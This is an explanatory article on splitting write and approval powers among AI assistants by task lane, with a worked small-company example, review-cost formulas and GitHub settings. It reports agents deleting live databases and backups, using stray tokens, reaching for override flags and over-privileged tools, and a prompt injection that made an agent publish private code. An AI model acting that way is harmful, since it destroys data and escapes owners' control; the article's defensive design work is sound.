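# Allocating write and approval authority among several AI assistants by task

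## What are write and approval authority, and why divide them?

An AI assistant, or agent, is an AI system that can answer in text and also use tools to act on files, accounts or services. Write authority is the power to change something that others rely on, such as a file, a customer record or a live website. Approval authority is the power to let someone else's proposed change take effect. A team that works with several assistants must decide which ones hold each power, over what, and which decisions stay with people. Computer security has dealt with the same question for human users and ordinary programs since at least the 1970s. Most of the measured evidence about assistants comes from software development, where changes and approvals leave records.

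Imagine a company of three people, Ruth, Tomasz and Ines, that sells lesson-booking software to driving schools. It uses four AI assistants: one writes documentation, one writes application code, one makes database changes, and one reviews the others' work. Ruth set them up in one afternoon and gave all four the same key, which opens the code repository (the shared store of the program's source), the live database of every school's bookings, and the hosting account that holds the backups.

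Tomasz asks the database assistant to add a field for instructors' phone numbers. The assistant decides to test the change on a scratch database first, using a tool that empties the database at the start of every run. It gives the tool the live database's address by mistake, and the tool deletes every booking. The review assistant never sees the change because nothing requires the change to go through it. The documentation assistant could have caused the same accident, since it holds the same key.

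According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer reported that on 28 July 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, which then dropped all 22 tables of the live database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, lists the losses as nearly 130 tool listings, 21 comparison set-ups, and the users and their reviews. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the data. These details all come from one Reddit post by the developer, and the stakes were low because it was a personal project.

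People disagree about what went wrong. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma's maker, calls such accidents tool failures, and the company's new version has no scratch database to misconfigure. Antipov puts much of the blame on access: the agent could run dangerous commands directly on the live system, with no isolation, restricted role or manual confirmation. Madden has a product to sell, but the two diagnoses are compatible. Madden concedes that no tool can physically stop a process with the production keys from opening its own connection and running any command, so a safer tool removes only one way of wrecking the live database.

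### Five powers inside "full access"

What Ruth handed over looks like a single permission, but it contains five powers that she could have granted separately.

Read access lets an assistant see what a resource contains. This is mostly harmless for public documentation, but files sometimes contain passwords. Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, based on the founder's account, that in April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor found an access token in an unrelated file and then deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups. Being able to read that file let the agent delete everything the token gave access to.

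Proposing means preparing a change and showing it to others without altering anything they rely on. Writing puts a change into effect. Approving releases a change that someone else prepared. This can be as powerful as writing, because when a system automatically applies approved changes, the approver makes the final decision.

Administering is the power to change the permissions and approval rules themselves. It deserves its own name because whoever holds it can give themselves any of the other four powers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, a documentation assistant that has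 no access to the database but can edit the permission settings can grant itself access and then use it.

### Task lanes

One assistant does very different kinds of work, so it would be too coarse for Ruth to assign the five powers by assistant, for example by letting the database assistant write and the review assistant approve. A finer unit is the task lane, a bounded class of work defined by the resource it touches, the operations it allows, and the stage it has reached.

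"Edit the test copy" and "deploy" (putting a finished change into live service) are separate lanes. In the test lane, the resource is a copy of the database filled with invented customers, the operations include deleting whole tables, and the stage is development. In the deployment lane, the resource is the live database, the only operation is applying a change that has already passed review, and the stage is release. The database assistant may well work in both, with the same skill and nearly the same commands, but a mistake that wastes ten minutes of Tomasz's time in the test copy could lose the company its customers in deployment.

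The PocketOS incident shows how an agent's work in a test environment can affect production. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* recounts that the agent met a credential mismatch in a test environment, decided that a storage volume was the problem, and used a "blanket" token to delete it through the hosting provider. The volume was live, and it was deleted along with its backups in nine seconds. Nothing stopped the agent from deleting production data because the token wasn't limited to the test environment.

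Companies already vary AI's authority by stage of the software lifecycle, at least informally. Respondents interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) consistently described such variation within a single organisation. One organisation uses autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old systems but leaves high-stakes architectural decisions to people. At another, language models review code written by other language models, while people still handle architecture. These accounts describe practice but don't measure whether authority is divided in the right places.

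A lane becomes enforceable when someone writes a grant, which records what one principal may do in that lane and under what limits and conditions. A principal is the person or assistant that receives the authority and answers for its use. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability in a computer system" in their glossary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant name the resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. For the phone-number job, a grant might allow the database assistant to add columns to the test copy until Friday without approval, but not to pass this permission on.

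A small team should not divide authority into too many lanes. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. Three people with sixty lanes will soon bypass them, probably by going back to one key. It makes sense to split a lane where the consequences of a mistake change sharply, as they do between the test copy and the live database.

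### Least privilege and separation of duties

Two rules from older computer security do most of the work of dividing authority.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, the documentation assistant can edit the help pages but has no database password. The main benefit is that an accident can affect less of the system. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused.

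Least privilege is harder to apply to AI assistants than to the software it was designed for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until a user types it. If the instruction is to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the next instruction is to summarise the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Taken literally, least privilege requires a new policy for every instruction, and the paper treats writing these policies automatically as an open research problem. Task lanes are a compromise that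 allows more than a single task requires but much less than everything the assistant might need.

Least privilege also leaves a gap, because somebody eventually has to change the live database, and anyone who can change it can also change it wrongly. Separation of duties addresses this by requiring at least two principals to act together to produce a sensitive result. David Clark and David Wilson described it for business computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), using purchasing as an example. One person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment, so paying for goods that never came would take collusion or mistakes by several people. In the booking company, the database assistant prepares the change to the live database and Tomasz releases it.

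Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar rule, which they called separation of privilege. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because separate people or programs can hold the keys, and then one accident or breach of trust is not enough to defeat the lock. This works only if the holders are separate. Ruth's four assistants share one key, so the database treats them as one principal. A rule that requires two principals would either block all of them or count the same key twice.

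### How a change goes through a pull request

Software teams on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, put these ideas into practice through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, held for checks and approval before anyone merges it. Much of the evidence about assistants comes from pull request records. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. Suppose the application assistant has to fix a bug that books two learners into one car.

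The assistant first makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code alone, and saves its edits there. It then opens a pull request, which shows everyone the exact lines it proposes to change. Automated checks run, such as a test that tries to double-book a car and fails if the booking goes through. A reviewer reads the changed lines, then comments, asks for alterations or approves. Someone then merges the change, which makes it part of the shared code. Whether merging also releases the new version to customers depends on how the company has set up deployment, so merging and deploying can be separate lanes.

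None of this is binding unless a rule enforces it. A repository's owner can protect the main branch so that merging requires an approval and passing checks. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that a required check counts as satisfied when its status is successful, skipped or neutral, so a test that never ran may not block a merge. Another setting cancels an approval if someone later adds to the change. GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* describes a third setting, which enforces separation of duties by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push (send edits to the branch).

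GitHub's standard roles, however, bundle the five powers in a way that does not help Ruth. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out what each role permits:

| Power | What it means on GitHub | Lowest role that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | View and copy the code | Read |
| Proposing | Send a pull request from a fork (one's own copy of the repository) | Read |
| Writing | Push edits to the repository; merge a pull request | Write |
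| Approving | Approve a pull request where the repository requires reviews | Write |
| Administering | Manage access and branch protection rules | Admin |

An assistant needs few permissions to propose changes. The application assistant could do most of its work with Read access and a fork. But a review assistant needs the Write role for its approval to count, and that role also lets it push code and merge. The Write role also covers editing the automated workflows that run the checks, so an assistant that holds it may be able to alter the tests its own work must pass. To separate these powers, the company has to add protection rules on top of the roles. It also has to keep the Admin role away from the assistants, since an Admin can change the rules and can merge into a protected branch with no approving review.

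Approval and merge records can also mislead. An approval shows that a party with the authority to approve did so, but Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that it does not record what that party understood. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) traced 54 merges attributed to automation in the logs and found that in 33 of them a person had completed the review and made the decision before a bot carried out the merge.

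### Competence, affordance and authority

People who ask whether an assistant "can" change a database may be asking about its competence, its affordance, or its authority. Competence is what the assistant can work out, such as the command that deletes a table. Affordance is what its tools let it attempt, such as sending that command through a terminal with a network connection. Authority is what the surrounding system allows to take effect. If the database account the assistant uses doesn't have permission to delete tables, the assistant has the competence and affordance to delete one but not the authority.

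Other writers draw these distinctions differently. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups tools, permissions and reachable systems under "action space". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances from permissions, and advises first asking whether the task needs a given affordance, then using permissions to narrow whatever remains. The finer division is more useful to Ruth because the three can change independently. For example, a new model can make an assistant more competent while its grants stay the same, and a forgotten token in a file can widen its authority with no change to the model.

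An instruction such as "never touch production" may influence what an assistant tries, but it doesn't take away any of the assistant's authority. Madden describes tools that block a dangerous command but name the override flag in the same error message. An agent trying to finish its task then uses the flag. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that if a guard relies on a model's judgement and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%. A correctly configured database account without permission to delete blocks every attempt.

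Ruth gives Tomasz full access without worrying, but permissions that are tolerable for a person may be too wide for an assistant. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) explains why. An employee's formal permissions sit inside a larger system of supervision, professional obligation and fear of consequences, and employees often hold back from permitted actions because the circumstances look wrong. Software lacks those restraints. Assistants do show something like restraint at times, but in the July accident, by Antipov's account, the tables were already empty when the agent broke off, said it had to check for damage, and told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame.

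### What changes with several assistants

With one assistant, Ruth mostly has to decide how much to let it do. Adding a second lets one propose and the other check, which gives the company some separation of duties without Tomasz reading every line. That saves a team of three a lot of work. The check's usefulness depends on the two assistants making different mistakes, and assistants that share a model or the same faulty instructions may miss the same errors.

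Assistants can also ask one another to do things. Suppose Ruth takes the database key away from the documentation assistant. While updating a help page, it reads in a message that an old account should go, and it asks the database assistant to delete the account. The database assistant has the authority and complies. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for a requester who had none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the helper assistants an agent calls on may have separate memories and credentials, which creates more opportunities for their authority to differ from what a person delegated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that authority should shrink as it passes along such a chain, so that a downstream agent never receives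 more than the principal meant to grant. Ruth's database assistant would then have to check whose request it was carrying out, which it cannot reliably tell from a shared key.

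## How much may each assistant change on its own?

An assistant should make changes on its own in a lane when checking each one first would take more effort than preventing the mistakes is worth. For Ruth, that effort is mostly Tomasz's time. To estimate the harm from mistakes, she needs to know five things about the lane: whether the company can undo a change, how far damage would spread, how soon someone would notice a fault, whether the assistant reads material from strangers, and how often it makes mistakes on this kind of task.

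### Five criteria for write authority

Few changes are fully reversible or fully irreversible, so Ruth should estimate the loss that would remain after recovery. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which differ greatly in how much loss remains after a company has cancelled or recovered what it can. At the booking company, Tomasz can restore an old help page in a minute. Restoring the live database from last night's backup loses every booking made since, and nobody can take back an email to all the schools. The best way to judge a lane is to rehearse the recovery by loading the backup onto a spare server, timing it and listing what is missing. The backup must also be stored where the assistant can't reach it, because the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the live data.

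A bad change first affects whoever relies on the resource that was changed. An error in a help page misleads the few people who read it that day, while a fault in the booking code affects every school at once. Ruth can judge how many would be affected by listing the people and systems that use the resource.

Damage also spreads to later work when an assistant builds on a faulty file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of professional work. Each edit was followed by an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect editor would have ended with the original document. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Newer models have since replaced them, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates, but the way errors built up still matters where one assistant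 rewrites the same file week after week. Two models scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but very differently after 20 (48.3% and 64.1%), so a short trial would not have shown the difference.

Time to discovery matters because losses pile up until someone notices. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents with an emergency stop that halted them all once losses reached the company's limit. When the stop registered losses instantly, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit, but with a delay of fifty time steps they reached 2.2 times. Ruth can check how long each past fault lasted and who found it. A crashed booking page brings phone calls within minutes, but a script that swaps two digits in some instructors' phone numbers might go unnoticed for months. For code, the time people's faults took to surface is a reasonable starting point. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compares later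 changes to agent-written and human-written code and finds no sign that defects in the agents' code take longer to surface.

An assistant that reads strangers' text can do harm without making an ordinary mistake, because the text may contain instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported case of an agent that read its user's private repositories and published them because of an instruction planted in a public code repository. A clean record on ordinary material is weak evidence of safety against such attacks, since the attacker chooses the input. Several assistants can also fail together. In public test records that Mohammadi analysed, a planted instruction produced the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it.

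Ruth should therefore list everything each assistant reads, including web pages, support emails and comments on code. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa include a rule from Meta that no single session should combine untrusted text, sensitive data, and the power to change things or send information out.

The error rate has to be measured for each kind of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects merged 82.1% of agents' pull requests for documentation but 66.1% of those for new features, though reviewers may be less strict about documentation. It also matters whether the assistant is adding or deleting. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tests twelve models on 200 coding tasks that require only deletion, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0%. Most failures left unwanted code in place, but some models deleted too much, which would be far worse in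 a database.

Counting rejected pull requests overstates the number of faults. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejections and finds visible signs that the agent failed in only 126 of them (35.7%). Others were duplicates or had gone stale, and 117 had too little evidence to classify. Counting reverts, where a team undoes a change after accepting it, probably understates faults, because teams miss some and repair others in different ways. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) puts the revert rate at 1.1% for changes by the coding agent Claude Code and 1.6% for changes by people. Ruth could start with a guess between her own company's rejection and revert rates and correct it as reviewers record real faults.

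### When is a review worth its cost?

These judgements fit into a short rule. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault, d the chance that a review catches it, L the loss if the fault goes through, and c the cost of the review. L depends on how easily the change can be reversed, how far its effects spread and how long a fault takes to discover, while p depends on the assistant's error rate and its exposure to text written by strangers.

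Without a review, the expected loss from one change is p × L. A review costs c and still lets some faults through, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. The review is worth having when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

**p × d × L > c**

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler version that assumes review catches every fault, so review is worthwhile whenever p exceeds c divided by L. Ruth should keep d in the rule, because even a review with a small c is a waste if it rarely catches faults.

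The table applies the rule to three of the company's lanes. All the figures are invented, including a review cost of $5 and a 60% chance that a review catches a fault.

| Lane | p | L | Loss a review prevents per change (p × d × L) | Loss that remains after review | Review before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 2% | $50 | $0.60 | $0.40 | No |
| Application code | 3% | $2,000 | $36 | $24 | Yes |
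| Database changes | 1% | $100,000 | $600 | $400 | Yes |

The database assistant needs the most review, even though it makes the fewest mistakes. Ruth would have given it the most freedom if she had ranked the assistants by accuracy alone.

Her guesses can also be rough. Reviewing documentation would save money only if a typical fault cost more than about $417, and reviewing database changes would lose money only if the assistant made fewer than one fault in 12,000 changes. Better estimates are worth the time only in lanes where p × d × L is close to c.

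Even with every change reviewed, Ruth's expected loss in the database lane would be $20,000 a year at fifty changes a year. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates yearly expected loss by multiplying the number of actions by the fault rate, the share of faults that get past the control, and the loss from each of those faults. Ruth therefore also needs to reduce the loss from each fault. If frequent, tested backups brought it down to $2,000, her expected loss would fall to $400 a year. Review would still be worthwhile, since it would cost $5 per change and prevent $12 of expected loss.

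Reviewing everything to be safe has a drawback that the formula doesn't show, because c and d depend on how much there is to review. If the assistants produce 40 changes a day and Tomasz can read 25, the queue grows by 15 a day, and he will probably start to skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, which even careful people make when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Sending every help-page edit to Tomasz could therefore lower the chance that he catches a fault in a database change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's load and planting known errors in the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. The planted errors would also let Ruth measure d.

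Reviewing a sample of actions can be better than reviewing all or none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a lane where unreviewed errors feed into later work, so each one does more harm as the unreviewed share grows. Let a be the share of actions that go unreviewed, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action alone, and β the strength of the feedback. The average cost per action is then (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa). When h is greater than c, reviewing everything minimizes this cost. When h is smaller, the best unreviewed share is (c − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c and the best share is 0.78, so a reviewer should check about a fifth of the actions. Nobody at the booking company knows β, but the result supports sampling in a lane where assistants build on one another's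 unreviewed work.

### Where the average misleads

The $50 loss for documentation is an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst losses could be. Suppose that one documentation fault in a thousand wipes a shared folder that also holds the company's contracts, at a cost of $40,000. The average loss would rise only to about $90. A review would then prevent about $1.08 of loss per change, so under the rule Ruth still wouldn't require one. But at 5,000 edits a year, she would have roughly a one-in-ten chance each year of a loss that could close the company.

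An AI agent asked to renumber pages accidentally deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Renumbering pages is a harmless task, but the agent had enough access to delete the files.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that no weighted average can rule out this sort of problem. For example, if a critical test carries a tenth of the weight, an assistant that scores zero on it and 100% on everything else averages 90%, and so beats an assistant that scores 80% on everything. The paper's remedy is a set of hard gates, all of which a system must pass before its average counts.

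For Ruth, a gate is an operation that no assistant may perform unreviewed, whatever p × d × L comes to. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a product with gates of this kind. It sorts agents' actions into 33 classes by severity, and agents can never earn the right to perform 13 of them unattended. Taneja and Weber work for the company that makes the product, so their choice of classes is an example rather than independent evidence. Removing the permission altogether is often the best gate. If the documentation assistant can't delete files or open the contracts folder, the $40,000 loss can't come from this lane, and $50 becomes a fair figure again.

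The rule also treats each change separately, and several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company had a $250,000 exposure limit, and each of its fifty agents could place orders of up to $50,000. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average.

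A shared running total of estimated losses solved this in the simulation. Before admitting an order, the system cautiously estimated the loss that would remain after recovery, and it refused the order if adding that estimate would take the total over the limit. No run then exceeded the limit, although the system admitted only 14% of the orders in the rush. When Mohammadi halved the estimates to imitate bad ones, 32% of runs exceeded it. Ten agents stayed within the limit without a shared total, so a combined daily cap on how many live records the assistants may change is probably enough for four of them.

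### The company's lanes and rights

The rule and the gates determine all of Ruth's rights. In this company, merging a change to the application code also releases it to customers.

| Lane | What an assistant may do alone | What needs approval, and from whom | What permissions block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages, from the company's own notes | Documentation assistant edits and publishes text | Nothing; Ines reads a sample each week | Deleting pages, opening other folders |
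| Help pages, from customers' messages | Documentation assistant writes drafts | Publishing: Ines | Publishing directly, reading live bookings |
| Application code on a branch | Application assistant writes and tests code | Nothing | Changing the shared code or the required checks |
| Merging application code | Application assistant opens a pull request | Merging: the review assistant, or Tomasz if the change touches login, payments or personal data | Merging without approval |
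| Test database | Database assistant does anything, including deleting tables | Nothing | Connecting to the live database |
| Structure of the live database | Database assistant prepares a script | Running the script: Tomasz, through the release system | Connecting directly |
| Deleting live data; all work on backups | Nothing | Ruth or Tomasz does the work | Any access by an assistant |
| Permissions, approval rules and keys | Nothing | Ruth does the work | Any access by an assistant |

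All four assistants may read the code and the help pages. The database assistant may also see the names of tables and columns in the live database, but not the bookings in them. The review assistant reads every proposed change to the code and writes only comments and verdicts. These access limits cannot work while the assistants share one key.

Help pages take up two rows because the documentation assistant makes some edits after reading customers' messages. The kind of edit and the average loss are the same in both rows, but a customer's message could contain an instruction to publish something. The assistant therefore handles messages in a separate session that can only produce drafts.

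Ruth also needs a default for work that fits no row. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order: block what the rules forbid, allow what they explicitly permit, and send everything else to a person. The paper also warns that coarse classes of action block safe work, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. If people keep receiving the same harmless request, Ruth can add a row for it.

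### Tasks that cross lanes

The phone-number job from the start of this example needs changes in three lanes: a new column in the database, a new field in the booking form, and a new paragraph on a help page. Giving one assistant all three rights for the afternoon would recreate the shared key, even though it would be convenient.

Ruth should split the job into three changes and handle each separately. The empty column comes first, since the existing code ignores it. The form follows once Tomasz has released the column, and the help page comes last. This order lets the company stop after any step without breaking anything. Each assistant hands over a finished result, such as the column's name, but never a password or permission to act.

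Some jobs can't be split, such as a script that copies data to a new column and deletes the old one in a single step. The strictest applicable lane should govern the whole job. In Taneja and Weber's product, a command that matches several classes likewise gets the most severe one.

Combined access can still be dangerous when a job is split among assistants. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance, *Least privilege for AI agents*, warns that an agent connected to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system but can combine them in ways nobody authorised as a whole. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

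Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest tracking what each session has read. Once a session has read both text from strangers and private data, it may not write anywhere public, even if it has since given up access to the data, because the information is still in the model's context. Starting a new session doesn't help if it reads the same material. A person can keep that material out of a session by summarizing what the assistant needs. For example, Ines could read a customer's complaint and describe the bug in two lines of her own, and the application assistant would work from her description without ever seeing the message.

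### Rights by role, by task or on request

Ruth's table gives each assistant standing rights, which she sets in advance by role. These rights take little work to run and are easy to check. Microsoft's guidance recommends building such roles around small units of work and separating reading roles from writing roles. It warns that without this separation, a team can give an agent a broad reading role, then grant wider access than it intended when the agent's job grows to include fixing the problems it finds. With separate roles, someone has to decide to add the power to write. The guidance also calls for extra approval before an agent deletes or exports data or changes privileges. Microsoft bases this advice on experience and gives no measurements of how well it works.

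A standing role still allows more than any single task requires. An alternative is to set permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that reads the written task before work begins and predicts which of 15 permissions it requires. The agent receives a permission only if its department's role allows it, the prediction includes it, and no rule forbids the combination. The test used 600 synthetic tasks from a fictional company with six departments, and each task was labelled with the permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

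Noyan compared the results with a baseline that gave every task all 15 permissions, counting dangerous permissions more heavily. Limits by role removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. That is a large improvement, but the measure also counts permissions that the system was wrong to remove, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The downside was that 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. In practice, each of those would fail or send the user another request. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly deny something in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried instead of the small one, wrongly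 denied something in 11% of tasks but granted too much in 42%. At the same settings, the small model wrongly denied something in 21% of tasks and granted too much in 23%.

The rules against combinations added nothing while the predictions worked. When Noyan removed the predictions to imitate a successful attack, the rules blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks, because the department's role held both halves of a forbidden pair even when a task used only one. Noyan expects the system to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description, but tested only honest tasks.

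Even a company that never builds such a system can use the finding that the permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the excess grants. This happened because the permission covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan proposes splitting that permission by sensitivity. Ruth has done something similar by letting the database assistant see column names but not bookings.

The other alternative is to start small and extend rights on request, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call elastic least privilege. An agent always holds a small baseline of rights and can borrow more within limits set by its owner, but some operations and combinations are always forbidden. Borrowed rights expire, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. They also use up a budget that refills over time, and the agent loses all of them if the budget runs out.

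More powerful rights have a higher price per minute. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The system multiplies the total by 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties in Meta's rule, and by 3 when it has two. Repeated requests cost extra.

In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build after reading public comments, so it already has one property. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute, before anything is added for repeated requests. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only when it has a fix, and returns both rights promptly uses 93 units. If it borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240.

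The proposal is also meant to reduce the number of permission prompts users see. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, which suggests that users give many prompts little thought. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. It obtains eight before the budget stops it, and the owner sees a single request covering 22 more. The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing anything.

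These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works. No one has measured how often the proposal would wrongly deny a request. It would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop an agent from working. The budget limits how long an agent holds a right but not how much harm the agent does with it, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

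Elastic least privilege also relies partly on agents choosing the lower-privilege option when they can see how much privilege each option carries. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) had already found that many models pick more powerful tools than they need, especially after a temporary failure. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same 544 scenarios to test whether privilege labels would help. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six can do the job, but each ordinary tool fails the first time an agent tries it.

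For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels did more to delay the use of powerful tools than to prevent it. The model used a powerful tool too early in 38.4% of scenarios without labels and 19.1% with them. But it often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway, so the share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51.1%, the largest gain among the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely misused a powerful tool, but it often gave up after the temporary errors and, without labels or the instruction, completed only 19.9% of scenarios. All eight models are older than today's leading ones, but a setup that leaves about half the scenarios unfinished or finished with excess power still needs permissions that the agent can't override.

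For a company of three, standing roles with narrow write rights are the best starting point, because Noyan's system would interrupt too much work and nobody has yet tested the elastic one in practice. When the database assistant needs an unusual right, Ruth can still borrow the idea of an expiry date, granting the right for an hour and having the system withdraw it automatically. Microsoft warns in its guidance that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. She could also run a task classifier that records its predictions without blocking anything. Its wrong guesses would then not interrupt anyone's work, and she could use the log to find rights that an assistant holds but seldom seems to need.

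## When may one assistant approve another's work?

One assistant may approve another's work in a lane if it meets four conditions. It must not have written the change or made the last edit. It must be able to test the change against something outside it. Somebody must have measured how many faults the assistant catches in that lane. And it must have no power over the approval rules. Ruth's table lets the review assistant approve most merges of application code, but she hasn't yet measured how many faults it catches, so she should start it with less approval authority.

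### Comments, verdicts and approvals that count

A reviewer can hold one of three grants. With a commenting grant, it points out problems and people decide what to do about them. With an advisory grant, it also gives a verdict, such as "ready to merge", but the verdict does not affect whether the change can go ahead. With an approval grant, its verdict satisfies the approval requirement.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product in which a team of agents looks for bugs in each pull request and can comment on it, but people still decide whether to approve it. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is a good record for a commenter, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed. OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate when it trained its own code reviewer, because developers stop using a tool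 that raises too many false alarms. Missed bugs are a greater risk when an assistant can approve changes, because they may go straight to customers without a person having a chance to find them first.

In September 2026 GitHub gave Copilot, its AI coding assistant, the other two grants. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward merge requirements, but administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that does. The setting is off by default, and administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. Within a repository, they can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits (saved edits) after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses and Copilot has to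 review again.

Copilot's approval is enough if the repository requires only one. If it requires two, a person or another reviewer must also approve.

Ruth could use the limit on file paths to enforce a distinction she has already made, letting the reviewer approve changes to the calendar and the booking form but not to the folders for login, payments and personal data. Folders are only a rough guide to risk, however. A change to a shared function that counts lesson hours could alter what a school pays without touching the payments folder, so she should also stop the reviewer from approving changes to shared code that those features use.

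Approval lapses when new commits are added, as it does under GitHub's optional rule for human reviewers. This stops the application assistant from getting approval for a harmless change and then adding a harmful one.

### Did the approver write the change?

GitHub already applies a version of the first condition to people. Someone who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the required number, so somebody else has to approve it.

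What counts as "somebody else" is less clear when both the author and the reviewer are AI systems. In August 2026, GitHub began giving full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) finds that when an AI system reviewed a pull request written by Copilot, the reviewer was also Copilot 95.7% of the time.

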